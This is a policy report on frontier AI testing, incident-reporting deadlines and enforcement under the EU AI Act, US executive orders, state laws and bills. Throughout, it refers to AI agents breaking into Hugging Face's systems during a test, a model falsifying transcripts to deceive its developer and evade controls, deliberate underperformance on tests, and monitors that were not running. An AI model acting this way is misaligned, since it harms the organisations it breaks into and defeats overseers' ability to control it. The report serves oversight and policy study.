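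Three sets of rules set deadlines for telling the authorities about a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
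| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

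OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a day after it made the connection, well within the New York, EU and California reporting deadlines. Its Medicare notification, emailed on 10 September, would have missed all three. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due on 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, 17 August under the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, and 27 August under California's 15-day limit.

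But these deadlines may not have applied. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case might qualify, but an agent reading health statistics probably wouldn't. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches fits both cases better, although it is less clear how far the code applies to an internal research model. The Commission gained its power to investigate and fine such companies only on 2 August (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

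All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or determines that one has happened. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, and one that never looks for incidents may never have to report any. Legislators could correct this by requiring developers to search their past records after a serious incident, as Anthropic did voluntarily and urged others to do. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

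The deadlines also apply only to reports to authorities. The three rules set no deadline for telling an organisation that a developer's model has broken into its systems, though other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require the developer to tell it. The organisation often needs the information before the authorities do, because it has to fix the vulnerability and replace any stolen credentials.

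## What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, among other duties. These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

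### From the training plan to the market

Suppose the developer of Kestrel plans a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell access in Europe. Article 51 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission now describes as under review. The developer therefore has to notify the Commission within two weeks under Article 52, and can argue in the notification that Kestrel is an exception.

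The Commission can designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to EUR-Lex. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 55 then gives the developer four duties. It must evaluate Kestrel with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

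The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it does not create the kind of "release gate" Belfield describes. Article 55 also does not specify how much testing is sufficient or what level of risk is unacceptable.

### What the code of practice adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, Kestrel's developer defines measurable tiers and decides which would be unacceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By the release date, it must normally give the AI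 Office a report with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for that judgement.

The code's standards for evaluations address several reasons why low scores are hard to trust. Testers must try to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need a version of the model with few safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and support from engineers. The code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. The outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were much shorter, but they did not necessarily breach the code, because the figure is only an example and an outside team may be doing only part of the work.

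Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own, with two exceptions. The developer does not need external evaluators if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one it has already assessed. Nor does it need them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal, since few organisations can do this work and the access and pay a developer offers influence how many apply.

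Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the Commission derives the requirement from the duty to assess and mitigate risk, and the code of practice states it explicitly. Companies that signed the code have therefore accepted the requirement. If a company has not signed, the Commission might have to argue that an assessment without outside evaluators was inadequate.

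The AI Office is also working out which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. It presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, explains that evaluators should have expertise in the risk and skill in evaluation, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence, which is the difficult part because under the code the developer chooses the evaluator and may pay it. The AI Office says its views may still change.

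### Signing and not signing

The code is not legally binding, but providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts technical standards, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Providers that do not sign have the same duties under Article 55 and must find another adequate way to show that they meet them. The Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information and access, since it will know less about how they work. It can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

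Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta has not. Soares reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter, though the Commission's list names its sister company, xAI. No Chinese developer was on the list when the Commission published it in August 2025. The code's detailed promises may therefore not cover some models, including open-weight models from Meta and Chinese companies.

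### The enforcement ladder

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies | Since August 2026 |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk | None announced |
| Risk mitigation (Article 93) | When an official evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | None announced |
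| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | For an intentional or negligent breach, including a failure to provide information or access | None announced |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

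The Commission does not have to take the steps in order. It can evaluate a model for *compliance* only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, that condition does not apply when the Commission investigates *systemic risk*, although it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It could therefore test a model like GPT-6 Astra for systemic risk even if OpenAI had answered every question.

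The Commission can order mitigation measures only on the basis of an official evaluation. If it cannot test a model competently, it cannot order the provider to strengthen safeguards and has to fall back on blunter measures such as fines and market restrictions. Before ordering anything, it may hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

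### How an official evaluation would work

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July and in force since 10 August, sets rules for these evaluations. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters when a test needs millions of tokens per attempt.

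The Commission may ask for much more than API access, including the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. With this access, evaluators could repeat the experiments on evaluation awareness that alter a model's internal signals, or train a copy to see whether it had been hiding an ability. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, because a developer that learned the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

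The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, chosen through a public call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many qualified people, since the leading evaluators learned the work by testing models for developers. For example, the scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

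These rules are separate from the scoring system for evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the Commission's own experts from its scope.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless court proceedings extend it. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

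### Enforcement so far

Before August, the Commission depended on what companies chose to share. In March, an official complained that the larger providers were hesitant to provide information (Bertuzzi, 2026). In May, OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but after four or five meetings Anthropic had not yet given access to Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Britain's AISI had already tested Mythos directly. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

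Sources differ on the date of the first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be the date of the first requests, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them.

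Virkkunen said about ten companies received requests about safety and about twenty received requests about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation.

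Whether the companies had to answer is also in dispute, partly because the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. The Mondaq article describes a similar rule for certain AI *systems* under the AI Act, but calls the requests to *model* providers legally binding. The Act supports that reading, since Article 91 obliges a model provider to supply the information requested and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. Virkkunen had also said in advance that answering would become mandatory in August, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. If the AI Office sent the requests under Article 91, the title does not make them voluntary.

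OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their break-ins that summer before the public heard of them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. A month later, Virkkunen said that the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

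In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. No official evaluation of any model appears to have taken place by then. In September, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

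A case based on the break-ins would also depend on whether the Act applies to them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exclusion covers incidents during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this second argument some support, because its duty to assess risk extends to development. No court has considered either argument.

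On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, its term for embedded assessments. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade embedded evaluators, whether they should see models a company uses only internally, and when a company may delay or redact the evaluators' findings. The answers may shape what the AI Office expects of developers, but the workshop creates no new duty.

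### Self-declaration, dialogue and burden

In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to use its full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market.

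The complaint is largely accurate. Kestrel's developer estimates its own training compute, sets its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests, picks the outside evaluators, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its own incidents. Virkkunen conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

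The European Commission argues that talking to companies gets results sooner. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Dialogue lets officials correct a poor test before release, whereas a fine comes long afterwards. The early warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that companies do share information this way. But the hesitation in March and the insufficient documents in the autumn suggest that officials who rely on dialogue alone learn only what a company is willing to tell them.

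Companies complain of uncertainty and burden. When Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. The complaint about uncertainty has some force, since the code calls for outside testers to have "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice, and the scoring system for evaluators is unfinished. Burden is a weaker objection to checking what developers declare, because they already have to produce the tests and reports, and repeating a few of the tests would be more work for the Commission than for them.

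The Commission's capacity is the tighter limit. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Roughly ten companies received safety questions, so there are fewer than four safety specialists per company, and these specialists also have other work. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

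Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. With its current staff, it could pick one important claim from each, such as a low score on a biology test, and have independent experts rerun the test with full access. Companies would not know in advance which claim the office would pick, so they would have reason to be careful with all of them.

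## Testing rules and bills in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. The federal government relies instead on an executive order, an agreement with six companies and some private pressure. Three states require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. One bill in Congress would go further than the EU's AI Act by requiring developers to get government approval before each release.

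### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. His officials had dismissed the security risks of AI for months. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates their change in attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities.

The order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and others to develop classified benchmarks that identify models with advanced hacking abilities, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The developer of such a "covered frontier model" may then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that this access comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted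 partners. Companies have considerable influence over which models count as covered, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A classified benchmark has the same strengths and weaknesses as other private tests. A company that has not seen it also cannot tell in advance whether its next model will be covered. The benchmarks measure only hacking, so they could miss a model whose main danger is biological.

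### Voluntary on paper

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued later in June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the promise of voluntary testing meant little and that the order had created an involuntary pre-approval system. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over security fears. Ball wrote that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who would grant permission, knew what a company had to do to get it.

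The Fable case is better evidence than the OpenAI case. If the administration cut off a model that people were already using, the programme was not voluntary for Anthropic, whatever the order says. OpenAI received a request, which it could in principle have refused, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had. When the order came out, Senator Mark Warner warned that officials might use the testing partnerships to pressure companies. Ball is not neutral either. He wrote that he was not giving OpenAI's view, but OpenAI was one of the two companies affected.

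The White House said the order did not set up oversight of all new models. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, said officials had agreed to apply it only to models that were a real step up in hacking ability, such as Mythos. This is consistent with Ball's argument, which concerned models at or above the level of Mythos. The order may create something close to licensing, but only for the few most capable models.

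Ball expected the government to keep refusing general releases until it had a safety standard. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finalised its testing framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra a month later. That sequence fits Ball's account, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to wait until September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) took a similar view in December, writing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

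The framework appears to have still been unpublished in September. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's November survey of the rules, describes it only as a voluntary framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. A company that must meet unpublished requirements is worse off than one that needs a licence under a published law, because a law would at least give it criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

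### Who does the government's testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the civilian agency for testing frontier models. Under the June order, the NSA leads classified testing. CAISI still has no statute of its own. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill from June would have given it one, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary to oversee evaluations of American and foreign systems.

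CAISI also had trouble keeping staff at work. Ball wrote in June that the administration had hired a director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. The remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not even contact other agencies. Britain's AISI was testing Mythos at the time. These claims come from one critic and cover a single spring, but any bill that relies on CAISI has to fund it and protect it from such interruptions.

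### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: technical controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, an internal team that monitors safety, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The accord has no penalties. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

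The accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads this task force. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date.

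An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed standards to check against for its first month. The accord addresses the right problem, since its technical controls are aimed at break-ins like those of the summer, while the June order deals with what criminals could do with a released model. But the December milestones include no capability threshold and no test that a model must pass. They also don't require a company to publish an auditor's finding or stop work because of one.

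### What the states require

State laws have penalties, but they require less testing than they are reputed to. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not specify which tests to run, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

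New York's RAISE Act has much the same core duties. Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the state's House unanimously in May. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the bill repeats the transparency rules of the other two and adds an independent audit of whether a company complies with its own safety policies. Tam reports that the audits are annual and begin in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which Transformer took as a sign that they did not expect it to be burdensome. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk.

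The Illinois audit can only be as demanding as the framework it checks. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to stopping a release if a model completes 28 of 40 hacking exercises. An auditor can read the test records, count the completed exercises and see what the developer did next. But Stelling and colleagues found looser phrases such as "may consider" in most frameworks, so the first auditors may find that developers mostly comply with weak promises. A developer that expects an annual audit also has a reason to make its next framework vaguer. Illinois could prevent that by specifying the minimum that thresholds must contain.

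Definitions narrow the laws further. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hundred separate attacks costing $20 million each would do $2 billion of damage without qualifying. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state definitions with those in the June draft bill. The draft dropped the single-incident condition and did not require actual harm for an event to count as a safety incident. However, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which California's law covers.

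None of the three laws appears to let a state official block a model's release. They may affect federal policy more than they affect testing. In May, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, told Transformer that safety advocates would not accept a weak deal, and that having stronger laws enacted gave them more bargaining power.

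### From one national standard to a federal floor

The first serious federal proposal of the year was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. It would have made national the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). For three years, it would also have pre-empted (overridden) state laws on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named a California law on publishing summaries of training data as one the draft would override.

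Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer releases the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of state tests and audits would mostly repeat one another. Bullock thought the bill's sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. His objection carries a good deal of weight because he also called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and states that gave up their powers would depend on it to keep the federal rules up to date.

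In July the sponsors turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which still barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only state rules that protect people less than the bill does (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by early December.

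Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. That same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, following an outline in November. The table is based mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
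| When | During reviews of the developer, with no licence needed for release | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Against what standard | No binding federal safety standard | The government's conditions for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can block a release | The federal government, if the model is dangerous | The federal government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
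| Effect on state law | Overrides weaker rules, keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Only SAFE would place government testers inside the company and require a test before a model is used internally. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy, a Utah Republican, saying that the bill gives companies clear rules and leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. Few Republican sponsors would have defended state law a year earlier.

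SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. An organisation in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation from the developer, which would give developers a financial reason to isolate their tests properly even if no inspector would notice a fault. The other bills rely more on someone finding the fault first.

### Limits on the pace of development

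SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs such as training compute would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because measures such as METR's time horizon are too imprecise to show whether a model has improved faster than a rule allows. But a compute limit would miss improvements that need little compute.

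Anthropic's Dario Amodei included a simpler idea in his outline of 30 November: a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could check compliance using dates and records of who had used the model. The wait would be the same however dangerous the model was, so it would be too long for some models and too short for others. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks any slowdown is inadequate and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

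SAFE would also take effect too slowly. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once, but most of the bill would start only 18 months after the President signed it. If that happened in March 2027, those parts would start in September 2028. By comparison, OpenAI went from its first High cyber rating to its first Critical one in seven months.

### Who acts first in an emergency

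Several proposals would let officials stop a dangerous model, but they differ on whether officials would act before or after a judge reviews the case.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment before any hearing. The developer could then request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause would have replaced the informal restrictions Ball describes with a written order that a company could challenge.

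Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have had to show a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei's outline in November included government power to block unsafe models.

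Letting officials suspend a model before a hearing is the better rule when the danger is immediate. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days, and officials could easily spend that long assembling evidence for a court. If they suspend a model wrongly, a hearing within a week limits the developer's loss to that week. Anthropic's concern about abuse is still reasonable, so it matters that the July bill put the burden of proof on the Secretary.

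Narrow drafting could keep a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, from covering the kind of incident it is meant to address. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it would apparently have fallen outside the bill on both counts.

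### What Congress can pass

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump, who has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, will still be president and could veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

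That arithmetic favours SAFE over its rivals because its sponsorship is bipartisan, but it has only one Republican sponsor and would need the support of 31 Republicans. The same arithmetic gives the administration's informal system a good chance of lasting well into 2027.

### Licensing, private verifiers or voluntary tests

Schiff, who supports licensing, argues that self-policing won't work because there is too much profit in AI and too much of a collective-action problem, since a company that slows down for safety falls behind one that doesn't. A licence applies the same rule to all companies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, adds that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model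 before release, with a possible extension of another 30.

The main objection is that a licence's effectiveness depends on the agency behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, in which the force of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If, for illustration, each released four covered models a year and every review took 60 days, reviewers would face 1,200 days of work a year. They would need at least four teams working in parallel, and more when several companies released models in the same month.

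The rule for missed government deadlines matters as much as the standard. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release the model if the government misses its deadline, so an understaffed NSA would delay dangerous models without stopping them. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, the government could block a model by never reviewing it. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the implications of mandatory licensing "deeply concerning" and worried that even the voluntary order might become a way to punish companies for political reasons.

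Delay also has drawbacks for people outside the company. Ball notes that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argues that developers learn how to improve safeguards from large-scale public use, which a small group of approved customers cannot provide. His point about cost is convincing, but his point about learning applies only to mistakes that can be fixed quickly, such as a filter that frustrates biology students.

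The case for private verifiers is that they can change their methods faster than a legislature or regulator can change its rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports this model, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". METR's work gives the idea some support, since this small non-profit has repeatedly found things that developers missed. Competition might also spare the government from having to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more.

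Competition can lower standards too, if developers choose their verifier and prefer a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that a private market would have to be built from nothing, and that with so few laboratories the government could probably test faster and more independently itself. That seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, because a verifier without clearance cannot run a classified benchmark and one that can only write a report cannot stop a release. Private verifiers look more useful for slower work, such as checking whether a company's monitoring covers what it claims.

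One advantage of voluntary testing is that it already happens. Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a launch, and much of the record of Britain's AISI comes from access that developers chose to give. Companies may also share more with testers who cannot punish them. But a developer can withdraw when a test matters most, and a tester who depends on an invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Anthropic has already dropped one voluntary pledge to pause, partly because of what its competitors might do.

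The July break-in is a hard case for all three approaches. The model was unreleased, so a licence for release would not yet have applied, and nobody had to invite outside testers. A private verifier reviewing OpenAI's policies might have found good rules that staff weren't following. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the case, because government evaluators inside the company could have seen the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. But the draft requires testing before internal use, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. To cover this case, the law would have to set safety conditions for the tests and give somebody on site the authority to stop one.

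## Who checks the developer, and with what access

Licensing, private verification and voluntary testing all depend on an outsider finding out whether the developer's claims are true. How much the outsider can find out depends on the kind of check and on what the developer lets them see.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

The most direct check is to test the model again. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models to test with their own methods. An outside result can confirm or overturn the developer's score, but it doesn't show whether the developer then did what its safety framework required.

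A reviewer examines the developer's evidence instead. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for a review of a pilot risk report. A reviewer can spot a weak argument but may be unable to check its figures, and even an accurate figure can mislead. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported monitoring all but 0.1% of a large body of agent traffic, but its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

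A compliance auditor checks whether a company followed a written rule, and Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028. Passing does not show that a model is safe, because the rule may be weak, and a developer can fail for skipping a required test even if its model is harmless. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

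People often call all of this work auditing, which can make a short test sound like a judgment of the company. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting informal procedures.

### What each level of access can establish

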